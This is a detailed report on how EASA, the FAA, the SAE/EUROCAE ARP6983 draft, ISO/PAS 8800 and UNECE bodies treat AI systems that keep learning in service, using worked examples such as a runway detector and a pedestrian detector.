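EASA seems to be loosening its treatment of assurance levels. Safety assessors have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it might prevent. As mefby describes the draft, an applicant who demonstrates a net safety benefit could get a reduction of one level. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed floor, and an EASA governance board would judge each case. Issue 02 allowed no reduction for items inside the AI part of a system. If EASA adopts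 the idea, a runway detector whose failure could be hazardous might move from level B to level C, the highest level allowed by the cap in Issue 02. That would help a frozen detector a good deal, but there would still be no guidance for one that keeps learning.

The draft also allows what mefby calls "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data. A developer could use such a trial to measure how much a learning model's weights change over a year and whether its errors increase or decrease, provided that nobody relied on its output. But the results would come from a series of slightly different models, and EASA would still have to decide what they prove about the next one.

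### NPA 2025-07

EASA turns the concept papers into regulatory material through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four subtasks. EASA first proposes a general framework that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, then writes generic means of compliance and guidance for that framework. Next, it adapts the rules of the aviation domains that the Act names, and finally those of other domains, such as aerodromes.

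EASA opened the task with NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, allowing three months for comments, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Two of the limits from Issue 02 appear to have carried over, since Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2 and covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning.

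*Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, quotes EASA as stating that at this stage "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". The agency expects learning to happen offline, with new model versions introduced through controlled and documented changes. It also gives the initial limit on criticality and "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems" as examples of boundaries it has deliberately set.

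This wording reads as a prohibition, and Issue 02 contains nothing like it on online learning. EASA also presents the frozen-model limit and the cap on criticality as the same kind of limit, although in Issue 02 only the cap concerned what the agency would accept. The agency may have hardened its position between March 2024 and the proposal. It may equally have kept the old scope exclusion and reworded "not covered" as "not permitted" for magazine readers who mainly want to know what they can build.

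The public accounts do not establish whether the proposal prohibits online learning or merely excludes it from its scope. Only a scope exclusion would leave an applicant free to agree a method with EASA for a single project. EASA cites no clause in its statement to Halldale, and neither its web page for the proposal nor the paper it prepared for Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 mentions online learning. The prohibition is therefore known only from EASA's description of its proposal, and anyone who needs certainty has to look for the clause in the proposal itself. A scope exclusion carried over from Issue 02 is perhaps more likely, because the terms of reference base the work on that issue, but this is an inference from how the text was developed.

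Even a clear prohibition would have no effect yet, despite the present tense of "is not permitted", because EASA has not adopted the proposal. The framework also won't apply to any particular category of product until the planned second proposal links it to the existing aviation regulations. A developer who applied for approval today would face the same special conditions and project-by-project agreements as before.

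EASA's two statements to Halldale also differ in scope. The first concerns certification, which applies to aircraft, their equipment and some ground systems. The second concerns "safety-related AI systems", a wider class that would include a maintenance planning tool that nobody certifies. If that tool retrained itself every night on the day's inspection findings, only the second statement would cover it.

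The word "adaptive" could also cause confusion, particularly in training. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that AI makes adaptive training possible because it can draw on the large amount of data that flight training produces. A program can use a frozen model to pick a student's next exercise from that student's record. But a training company that read only EASA's remark about "adaptive or continuous learning" might conclude that such a program was forbidden.

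### Reactions to the proposal

No consultation comment on online learning appears to be public. The closest are remarks by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, in the Halldale article. They do not address online learning directly, but several of the association's demands would be hard for a learning system to meet. The association considers black-box systems, whose processing nobody can follow or track, unsuitable for safety-critical use. It wants AI certified to the same standards as anything else on the aircraft, with traceability throughout the life of the system. A frozen network is already difficult to trace, and one that changed its own weights between flights would be even harder to trace.

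The association's position on data may have more practical effect. It wants data generated by pilots to be used only with their specific collective consent and strictly within the scope of the originally certified system. If a runway detector learned in flight, every approach would produce pilot-generated training data. Taken literally, the demand would also restrict offline retraining, because a manufacturer that collects fleet recordings to build a better model is using them beyond the system it certified. EASA's preferred alternative to online learning depends on that kind of collection. The association also asks for the "iterative improvement" of AI components but does not explain where the data for this should come from.

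In a more general comment on the proposal, the regulatory team at CAE, a large maker of flight simulators, described the risk assessment as a continuing process in which organisations assess new hazards as they come to light and check that their countermeasures work. This is compatible with a frozen model, because people would do the learning and apply the results through an approved change.

### What EASA has left for later

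EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, but there is little sign of it. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was a routine update of the aerodrome rules, dated 28 April. In its September paper, EASA lists the first proposal and the draft of Issue 03 among its recent work but does not mention a second proposal. EASA consults only selected parties on some proposals, but the terms of reference for this task provide for a public consultation. If EASA has postponed the second proposal to 2027, any binding rule on online learning in European aviation will also be delayed.

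EASA's wider AI programme has no stated place for online learning. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides, Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, divides the current phase (2024 to 2027) into the rulemaking task, Issue 03 and work on AI-based tools, and lists a third phase called "pushing barriers". Cima and colleagues describe the third phase of the original roadmap as adapting the rules to future developments in AI, on the way to fully autonomous operations. Online learning could fit into that phase, but neither description mentions it. MLEAP, a research project that EASA considers central to practical AI assurance, studied how well models generalise, whether data sets are complete and representative, and how robust models are. For its AI conference in September 2026, the agency named reinforcement learning, large language models and knowledge-based AI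 as emerging technologies to discuss.

The only hint that EASA might reconsider is the phrase "at this stage" in the statement to Halldale, with no date or condition attached. More experience, which is the condition for raising the assurance caps, would be of limited use here. Ten years with frozen detectors could show that learning assurance works and justify raising the cap to level B, but would provide little evidence about how a detector behaves when its weights change.

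Online learning may first be allowed in tools that approved organisations use on the ground. In the September paper, EASA argues that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it can be trusted, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. EASA does not discuss learning tools in the paper, but by the same reasoning a maintenance organisation might not need to qualify a model that keeps learning and suggests where corrosion is likely, as long as inspectors still examine every area they examined before. The argument would fail if inspectors skipped the areas that the model marked as sound, and skipping those areas is the main reason to buy such a tool.

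## The SAE and EUROCAE draft standard and the FAA: only models that no longer learn

EASA sets objectives for learned models but expects industry to supply much of the engineering method through the draft standard ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EASA already refers to the draft in NPA 2025-07. The standard's first issue will cover only models that have stopped learning. The FAA, which takes part in the drafting, distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and has given "learning" AI a lower priority.

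### One committee for two regulators

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have been writing the draft standard together since 2019. Their members come from industry, aviation authorities and universities, and engineers from Airbus and Thales chair the EUROCAE group.

SAE and EUROCAE work jointly because manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic. The FAA and EASA can recognise each other's approvals partly because both accept the same technical standards, above all DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). If the two regulators required different evidence about learned models, a manufacturer would have to do much of the certification work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, think the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

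Monzon Diaz's *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* describes the new standard, ARP6983, as a layer between ARP4754, which covers the development of aircraft systems, and the standards for software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254). A company building the runway detector would follow ARP4754 until it had decided that the landing system needs a component that finds runways. It would then use ARP6983 for the data, training and verification of the model, and DO-178C to turn the finished model into software for the aircraft. A company with no machine learning in its product could ignore ARP6983.

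### The 2021 statement of concerns

The committee first had to find out where existing standards fail. Its remit allowed six months for this, but SAE issued the resulting report, AIR6988 (ER-022 in Europe), in April 2021, almost two years after the committee started. According to AIN (2021), the 61-page report contains a survey of AI techniques, an assessment of current standards, possible uses in the air and on the ground, and a staged plan for the new standard.

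The assessment is a gap analysis of the main standards for systems, software, hardware and safety assessment. These standards all assume that people write the requirements, but for a learned model the training data define some of them. If the training data for a runway detector include no images of runways in snow, its requirements are incomplete, and no reviewer will find the omission by reading the written requirements.

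According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the report, the committee also worried that training data might be incomplete or unrepresentative, that unintended behaviour would be harder to predict and detect, and that designers and users might be unable to interpret what a model does. It was also concerned about integrating models with conventional equipment. Engineers describe a model's performance in probabilities, while conventional equipment is deterministic, so the safety assessment has to account for the added uncertainty.

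A frozen model raises all of these problems. Learning in service would make most of them worse, since new training data would arrive too late for anyone to review, but neither the summary nor the abstract on SAE International's page for the report lists a separate concern about models that change in operation. In its scope note, the committee distinguished online from offline learning and postponed online learning until after the standard. The gap analysis behind the standard therefore seems to cover mainly frozen models, and extending the standard to online learning would probably require a new gap analysis first.

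### What Issue 1 covers

The committee presented the seventh draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. In the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE limit Issue 1 to "non-adaptive" machine learning in supervised mode, up to DAL C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. Issue 1 applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic, but leaves out human factors and information security. Pai had already described the first issue in 2023 as aimed at supervised, offline learning.

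The ceiling on assurance level takes effect early in a project, when the developer does a functional hazard assessment to list the ways a function could fail and grade the consequences. If the model needs a level stricter than the ceiling, the developer cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which works by consensus and includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. A level B runway detector is therefore outside the standard and also above EASA's cap.

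EUROCAE has described the restriction on learning in more than one way. The slides use "non-adaptive" and "offline", while the *Technical Work Programme* (2025) uses "off board supervised" machine learning. These terms usually mean the same thing, but they differ for a fleet that receives new weights from a server every night, because it is trained off board but still adapts. A strict reading of "non-adaptive" might also exclude a frozen model with a memory. The committee would avoid both problems by stating in the published text that the parameters stay fixed until an approved update replaces them.

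The committee's only stated reason for excluding online learning is that offline learning limits risk. This reason appears in a list of safeguards that also includes the hazard assessment, the ceiling on assurance level, and objectives that become stricter as the possible harm increases. The slides do not specify the risk or compare it with the risk that a frozen model becomes outdated.

A second item in the same list does more to explain the restriction. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not, and the sensors, processors and memory that support it as hardware subject to random failures. A runway detector that has learned a wrong offset at one airfield fits neither category. Its hardware works, its original design may have been sound, and the other nine aircraft in the fleet do not have the fault, whereas they would all have an ordinary software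 error.

On its working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks. But Monzon Diaz points out that a trained model is formally deterministic, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Its response to an input it has never met is still hard to predict. The restriction to models that no longer learn preserves the formal determinism, which online learning would remove, at least for anyone who did not know the current weights.

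### The machine learning constituent

The draft standard applies to what the committee calls a machine learning constituent. This is a "defined and bounded" set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, which the developer treats as a single entity for assurance. For the runway detector, the constituent would include the neural network, the code that crops and scales the camera image, and the code that converts the network's output into the corners of a runway. It would not include the camera or the conventional filtering and tracking.

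A constituent may contain several items or be only part of one. An item is a piece of hardware or software that engineers develop and verify as a unit. In a constituent with several items, the network might run on its own processor while a separate program prepares the images. A constituent is only part of an item when, for example, the network sits inside a larger program alongside ordinary code. In both cases, the usual standards are not sufficient within the constituent's boundary, and the new objectives apply there.

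The boundary works only if the parameters are fixed. The definition covers what a model needs for execution (inference) and leaves the training tools and data on the ground. A detector that learned in flight would need to carry its learning algorithm, a memory for recent images, and a source of correct answers such as the instrument landing system. These would all affect future outputs, so they would have to be inside the boundary. The images from future approaches would have to be inside it too, and a developer cannot define or bound those at approval.

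The handover to conventional software development also requires a finished model. The draft builds on EASA's W-shaped process, and according to Monzon Diaz, the machine learning part ends with a verified model description that software engineers can implement. The engineers must then show that the implemented model still performs like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't do this for each item separately and must check the model once it is integrated into the wider software or system. If the onboard model kept learning, it would diverge from the description, and engineers would have no fixed reference for the comparison.

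A developer might try to keep the boundary by restricting how far the model can change. Suppose only 20 of the network's weights can change, each between a minimum and a maximum. Every combination of those extremes would be a different version of the detector, giving $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, versions to test. Even that would not cover the values in between, where a neural network may behave worse than at either extreme. The approach might work for one or two parameters, but a network that can change so little might not learn anything useful.

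### A timetable that keeps moving

The expected publication date of Issue 1 has moved back several times.

| When stated | Expected publication | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | Monzon Diaz |
| August 2025 | June 2026 | SAE International and EUROCAE |
| Annual report for 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | EUROCAE |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |

Comments probably account for much of the delay. SAE's first ballot drew 1,800, and EUROCAE's public consultation from August to mid-September 2025 added many others. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE says in its annual report that the group has since reached strong agreement on the technical content. EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft on its page in late October 2026, and there is no sign that either body has published it since.

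The delay matters especially to EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's main worry about the standard is whether it will be ready in time for the rulemaking that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires. Meanwhile, EASA is proposing rules that refer to a draft that can still change.

Issue 2 is to cover more techniques, but the committee has named only reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to start with a report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard, due on 30 June 2027, and guidance would come later. The first gap analysis appeared in April 2021, and the standard that followed it will have taken at least five years and eight months if it meets its current target. At that pace, guidance on reinforcement learning would arrive in early 2033. The second round should be quicker because the committee can reuse the structure of the first issue, but it could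 still take until the early 2030s.

Judging by their titles, none of the planned deliverables covers online learning. Besides the standard and the reinforcement learning report, EUROCAE lists reports on human factors and information security for the end of 2026, and supporting information and use cases for June 2027. The committee has not withdrawn its 2021 statement that it would take up online learning after the standard, but it has not given that work a number, a date or a subgroup. Its six subgroups divide the committee's work by stage of development and by subject, such as system safety, verification and human factors.

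### The FAA's two kinds of AI

The FAA supports the joint standard but has its own strategy, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency released it in August 2024, after its research advisory committee recommended in 2022 that it start work on AI assurance (FAA, 2024). One of the roadmap's seven principles is to differentiate between learned AI and learning AI.

Learned AI doesn't change during operation, so it corresponds to a frozen model. Learning AI corresponds to online learning and does change during operation, because the learning mechanism is part of the system. The FAA deliberately avoids the terms "offline" and "online" because a reader might take online learning to mean learning while connected to the internet. For safety, it considers the critical difference to be whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in operation.

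The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They require equipment to perform its intended function and its failures to be tolerable, whatever technology it uses. There is no accepted way yet to show that a neural network meets these requirements, and the agency plans to develop one through research, industry standards, and early projects with low-risk functions. In 2024 it thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. A developer may retrain a learned model on data from service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance.

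The FAA accepts that this cannot work for learning AI, because "it is not possible to qualify each version". The safety argument would have to address the learning itself, either by building assurance into the operating environment or by making it part of the learning process. The agency is cautious mainly because a system may adapt in a way that lowers its performance and weakens its original safety case, and because it may learn something wrong, anomalous or true only of a few situations. The runway detector that learns from a faulty satellite position is an example of the second risk. New regulations may be necessary, and the FAA mentions active performance monitoring and recurrent certification as possibilities.

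Recurrent certification would mean approving the system again at intervals. For the ten detectors at the flying school, an inspector might test each unit's current weights every six months. This would catch a detector that had become worse since the last test, but only after it had flown with those weights, so something else would have to protect the aircraft between tests. The FAA does not describe the idea in this much detail. It calls methods for learning AI a lower priority and says more research must come before any focused work. In 2024 it expected the subject to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027.

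The roadmap's schedule matches that ranking. Several of its dated research tasks are explicitly about learned AI, such as a catalogue of unexpected behaviour that was due at the end of 2025, but none is about learning AI. The FAA also lists the SAE and EUROCAE standard as one for "learned AI safety assurance". The most favourable mention of learning in service is about a maintenance tool used on the ground. Some companies compare a real component with a digital model of it and call for repairs when the two diverge. The FAA suggests that AI could make this comparison more thorough, particularly if the system may learn over time.

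Industry had asked the FAA to be more permissive. Slides for the agency's research advisory committee, which the FAA (2021) has published, describe a product that falls short of the performance standard when new but exceeds it after learning. The presenters asked whether the FAA could accommodate such a product, in how many representative environments it would have to show the improvement, and whether a built-in monitor that alerts the operator to poor performance would be enough protection. The roadmap does not accommodate such a product. Learned AI has to pass before it enters service, so the manufacturer would need to let the product learn during trials, freeze it, and submit the improved version.

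The roadmap is mainly about aircraft. For air traffic systems, the FAA proposed in March 2024 to add requirements to its software approval process to account for AI's special attributes, including "adaptive" and "learning" (FAA, 2024). It did not specify the requirements in its slides.

### What the FAA has published since

The FAA appears to have published no later statement on learning AI. It calls the roadmap a living document, but the 2024 version is still labelled Version I, and there seems to be no later one. The FAA had planned drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of 2024, and one or more position papers on particular uses of machine learning in early 2026. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. A draft could already have closed for comment, however, or a memo could have been written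 without being opened for comment.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a longer research report, reviews verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify airborne machine learning with confidence. It is dated June 2026 in the US transportation library, but the work ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it is a poor guide to FAA thinking after the roadmap.

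Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in technical meetings with industry, the agency has also described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements for a trained model. These include the model's precision, expected error, and sensitivity to small changes in the input, as well as how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For the runway detector, sensitivity might mean how far the reported runway edge moves when the image becomes slightly brighter. Like precision and recall, these measurements hold only for the parameters that were tested.

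### How the FAA and EASA differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's strategy as top-down and the FAA's as bottom-up. EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to projects. The FAA decides what evidence each project needs, as it did for Collins's altitude adviser, and plans to draw general guidance from those projects later.

The difference matters little in practice to a company that wants to certify a learning system now, because neither agency has a method for doing so. The FAA's roadmap is a strategy and forbids nothing, so an applicant could still ask the agency to agree on terms for one project. But the FAA wants to gain experience on simple, low-risk functions. It considers learning systems a research topic, so it would be unlikely to choose one.

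The agencies differ more in what they say about the future. EASA told Halldale that online learning is not permitted "at this stage", but did not describe a later stage. The FAA treats learning AI as a category that will need its own assurance methods, suggests where the assurance might go, and indicates roughly how long the subject will stay in research. This commits the FAA to very little, but developers can tell which questions it would want answered.

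EASA and the FAA also want different things from the joint standard. Apart from the timing, EASA insists that it keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems and that it reflect a wide range of industry experience. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on testing the model that flies. In principle, the FAA's preference suits a learning system better, because engineers can rerun a test whenever the weights change but cannot redo a development process that ended years earlier. Neither agency has objected to excluding online learning, as far as Bezzecchi and colleagues report.

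## ISO/PAS 8800: how the road vehicle specification treats learning in service

The scope clause of ISO/PAS 8800, the safety specification for AI in road vehicles, has no statement about frozen models like EASA's. The specification comes closest to the subject in a remark in the annexes that methods for retraining a model in service can be subject to "other requirements", which do not seem to be publicly described. The safety argument that ISO asks for still depends at several points on the model staying the same. A carmaker who read only the scope could miss this and conclude that a self-learning pedestrian detector was acceptable.

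### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed memory chip or a wrong limit in the braking software. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses that leave a function inadequate for a situation even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera system that misses a pedestrian in front of a low sun may be working exactly as designed. Learned models have many functional insufficiencies.

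ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 is only for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 also adapts parts of the general framework in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the cross-industry technical report.

A detector that learned something wrong in service would fit this framework better than the SAE and EUROCAE one, which covers only incorrect software and failed hardware. In a car, the learned error would count as a functional insufficiency. Engineers normally look for insufficiencies before release and correct the ones they find later with a new version for every car, but this one would have appeared after release, in a single car.

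ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that affects safety in series-production road vehicles, except in mopeds and in equipment unique to special vehicles, such as cars adapted for disabled drivers. It focuses on machine learning without going into particular techniques. It excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle but includes the effects of such AI on the vehicle's safety. A carmaker could not avoid the specification by moving the learning to a server, because ISO lists the trained model among the elements inside the vehicle. Even if the server sent new weights every night, the updated model in the car would be in scope, though the server's own development would not.

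Hazard analysis is also out of scope, since carmakers do it for the whole vehicle under the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO therefore assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions and can require the driver to take over.

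### The remark about "online methods"

Several parts of the specification could have settled whether a model may go on learning.

| Place | Contents | Bearing on online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, scope | Series-production vehicles, mainly machine learning | No exclusion |
| Clause 3, terms | Definitions of AI system and AI model | A model that keeps learning fits both |
| Clause 9.5, safety requirements | Derivation of requirements for supervised learning | None stated in the title; supervised learning can continue in service |
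| Clause 14.8.3, operation | Retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment | A changed model goes back through approval |
| Page 145, in the annexes | Remark on "online methods" for retraining | "Other requirements" can apply |

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) reports ISO's definition of an AI model as a construct that makes inferences or predictions from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This is narrower than the definition in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act because it leaves out systems that only follow rules people wrote in advance. It still covers neural networks and some older expert systems, and it doesn't require a model's parameters to stay fixed.

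ISO sells the full text, so the remark about online methods is also public only at second hand, in a footnote by Nolte and colleagues. They explain that their paper deals only with systems trained offline because systems that learn at run time "represent a whole additional category of challenges". They add that, according to page 145 of the specification, online methods for retraining, for example to learn a distribution shift, can be subject to "other requirements". A distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives, such as when electric scooters become common in a city but were absent from the training images.

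Nolte and colleagues describe online methods as learning "in an unsupervised fashion". If ISO uses the term in the same way, the remark does not cover a detector that corrects itself against another sensor, because that is supervised learning. Nolte and colleagues may equally have added the word "unsupervised" themselves, since no person supplies the right answers in most run-time learning.

The page number matters because the annexes begin on page 111 and ISO marks all of them as informative. A carmaker can claim conformity with the specification without following an annex, and an annex cannot permit what the main clauses don't allow. The August 2024 draft also had annex sections on distributional shift and "AI model modification". The titles don't distinguish between modifications by engineers and modifications by the model itself.

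*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the specification very differently, listing "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data" as part of ISO's life cycle for AI. Taken literally, this would mean ISO recommends online learning, but the paper cites no clause for it. The phrase is probably a loose summary of clause 14.8, "Evaluation and continuous development", whose last part concerns retraining and reapproval. Nolte and colleagues cite a specific page and quote two words from it, so their account deserves more weight.

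ISO therefore neither prohibits online learning nor excludes it from the scope. The remark is best read as a conditional acceptance that doesn't state the conditions, and it is not binding. In practice, carmakers, like aircraft makers, have no method for showing that a system that learns in service is safe. A carmaker could still claim to follow ISO/PAS 8800 with such a system, whereas an applicant could not claim to follow EASA's Issue 02 or the SAE and EUROCAE draft. But the carmaker would have to persuade an assessor that the model meets every clause even as it keeps changing.

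### The safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Those clauses are harder to meet than the open scope suggests. ISO writes in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements to work. The specification instead focuses on an assurance argument that the developer builds for each project, a chain of claims and evidence supporting the conclusion that the AI poses no unreasonable risk. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the developer starts with the argument and the safety requirements, then prepares the data, develops the model, and monitors the system once it is in use.

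Nolte and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the links in the chain connect. An automated car drives along a straight city street with one lane in each direction and a row of parked vehicles at the side. A pedestrian is about to step out from between two of the parked vehicles.

The analysis starts with the behaviour of the whole car. The danger is that the car stays in its lane while going too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. This step is the same whether the car uses a neural network or hand-written rules.

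Engineers then look for a reason the car might fail. In this case, it cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do because nobody specified that there may be people behind parked vehicles. The remedy is to include hidden areas in the car's model of its surroundings and to require the car to respond to pedestrians who may be there.

Next, the detector needs requirements that engineers can test. Nolte and colleagues leave out numbers, but a simple calculation shows where one might come from. Suppose the car travels at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

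$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8.3 \times 0.5 + \frac{8.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 9 \text{ metres}$$

The detector must therefore recognise a partly hidden pedestrian at least 9 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the distance would be about 21 metres. The engineers might also require the detector to miss no more than one such pedestrian in 1,000.

Nolte and colleagues use the requirement for the detector to derive a rule that the training set must contain labelled hidden areas. ISO also sets out a life cycle for data sets that runs from safety analysis and design through verification and validation to maintenance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the result as a shift in the focus of safety work from the implementation towards the data and the tools.

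After training, the engineers test the detector on cases it has not seen. If it misses none of $n$ independent cases, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below $p$ once

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For $p = 0.001$ this takes 2,995 cases. The engineers also check whether any misses share a cause, test the detector in the complete system, and add the results to the argument as evidence for the claim about hidden pedestrians.

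If the detector keeps learning in each customer's car, the early steps still hold, because neither the safety goal nor the stopping distance depends on the weights. The data requirement fails first, because nobody labels hidden areas during a customer's drive and the car has to generate its own labels. When a pedestrian steps out into full view, the software can go back and mark that person in the earlier frames. But if the pedestrian waits behind a van until the car has passed, the software may record the frames as empty. Each such frame trains the detector to ignore a head showing above a bonnet. Where most people wait for cars to pass, these frames would repeatedly train the detector to miss the few who step out.

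The test result no longer applies either, because the 2,995 cases tested weights that the car no longer uses. A carmaker could restore part of the evidence by storing the test set in the car, running it after every update, and rejecting any new weights that missed a pedestrian. But a detector that keeps only the updates that pass will gradually adapt to those 2,995 cases, and its score will become a less reliable measure of how it performs on other streets. The automatic test would also miss new kinds of error that the stored cases don't contain. To find those, engineers would have to examine the failures of each car separately.

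The safety argument can stop being valid even if the model is frozen. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points to clause 8.4 e), in which ISO warns that certain operating conditions can affect the argument's validity. If taller cars become popular, for instance, they hide more pedestrians than the vehicles in the training images did. ISO therefore calls for people to re-evaluate the argument periodically. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of an AI system that estimates a battery's charge, reports that the safety requirements, as well as the evidence, may need adjusting during operation. ISO thus expects people to revise the argument over the life of the vehicle and to produce a new version of the model if they need one.

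### The revision

On 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publishing the specification, ISO decided to revise it. ISO recorded the decision as stage 90.92, its code for a standard "to be revised".

ISO first planned to publish the revision as another publicly available specification, in two parts, but abandoned both. It ended work on the second part on 16 March, according to its record for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). By then ISO had opened a preliminary project for a full international standard, and on 7 October it registered two parts of the new standard in its work programme. A full ISO standard commonly takes about three years after registration, which would mean publication in late 2029, a year before ISO must convert or withdraw the present document.

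ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set out the safety life cycle and general requirements for any AI technology, and is meant to support "future extensions to new AI methods". Neither part's scope mentions online learning. The phrase about extensions allows for it only if the committee counts it as a method, and the same condition applies to EASA's plan to add techniques one by one.

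The scopes are weak evidence of what the finished standard will contain. The 2024 scope did not mention online learning either, but the annexes contain a remark on it. The committee will have to take a position in Part 2, at least by implication. If the requirements for all AI technologies assume a finished model, they exclude online learning in practice. If they don't, the committee needs to explain how a developer can test a model that is still changing. A definition of "online methods" in Part 1 would be an early sign of the committee's position.

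The same working group has also started a technical report with worked examples. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, gives 2 June 2026 as the starting date but doesn't list the use cases. If one of them involved a model that adapts to an ageing battery or a particular driver, the group would have to deal with the question sooner.

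### What UN regulators have said

WP.29, a forum under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopts the UN vehicle regulations, which are binding in the countries that apply them. Its working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, has discussed self-learning systems since at least 2021.

That year Russia proposed that GRVA treat AI as ordinary software and write no design requirements for it, arguing in part that AI's performance was impossible to verify. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, disagreed and named black-box testing and statistical methods as ways to verify it, according to the record published with UNECE's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). CLEPA thought regulators instead needed to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the whole fleet. GRVA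 ran out of time to discuss this.

Type approval covers a type of vehicle, and every car the maker sells has to match it. If all the cars change in the same way, they are still one type, so an authority can examine the new version once. But if each car learned from its own journeys, the cars would soon differ from one another.

GRVA came closer to a position in September 2022. According to the session record with UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the representative of OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, spoke about online learning and supported what he described as GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment, under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. The representative of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, said that such software would have to be frozen and tested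 first. Abate (2021) had already said, in slides that the agency hosts, that software needs testing before deployment whether or not machine learning produced it, and that later updates have to follow the manufacturer's update process.

OICA took this line although it represents the manufacturers, and the record shows no request from it to exempt small changes that a car makes to itself. It is also unclear from the record whether a change of weights inside one car counts as a "new version". If it does, online learning in any function relevant to type approval would need approval for every update, and would no longer be online learning in the sense that matters to regulators.

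WP.29 adopted a text on AI in June 2024. The summary of UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) includes recommendations that software updates from AI "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification" and that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment. The first recommendation is the nearest thing to a prohibition of online learning for cars, but it is weaker than it sounds. Before adoption, GRVA changed the title from "resolution" to "guidance document" to reflect how immature the text was, and Canada and the European Commission had doubted whether WP.29 needed to endorse it. The summary also gives no threshold for "significantly", so a manufacturer might argue that a detector which adjusts slightly to one city's street lighting still performs the certified function.

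Authorities would struggle to judge such a claim. Britain's Department for Transport told WP.29 in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) that several UN regulations, including those on braking and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but that no UN framework exists for assessing AI in safety-critical systems. In March 2025, Britain and Germany added in a proposal (UNECE, 2025) that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. WP.29 responded by setting up an informal working group on AI. ISO's working group presented ISO/PAS 8800 to that group in October 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN vehicle documents.

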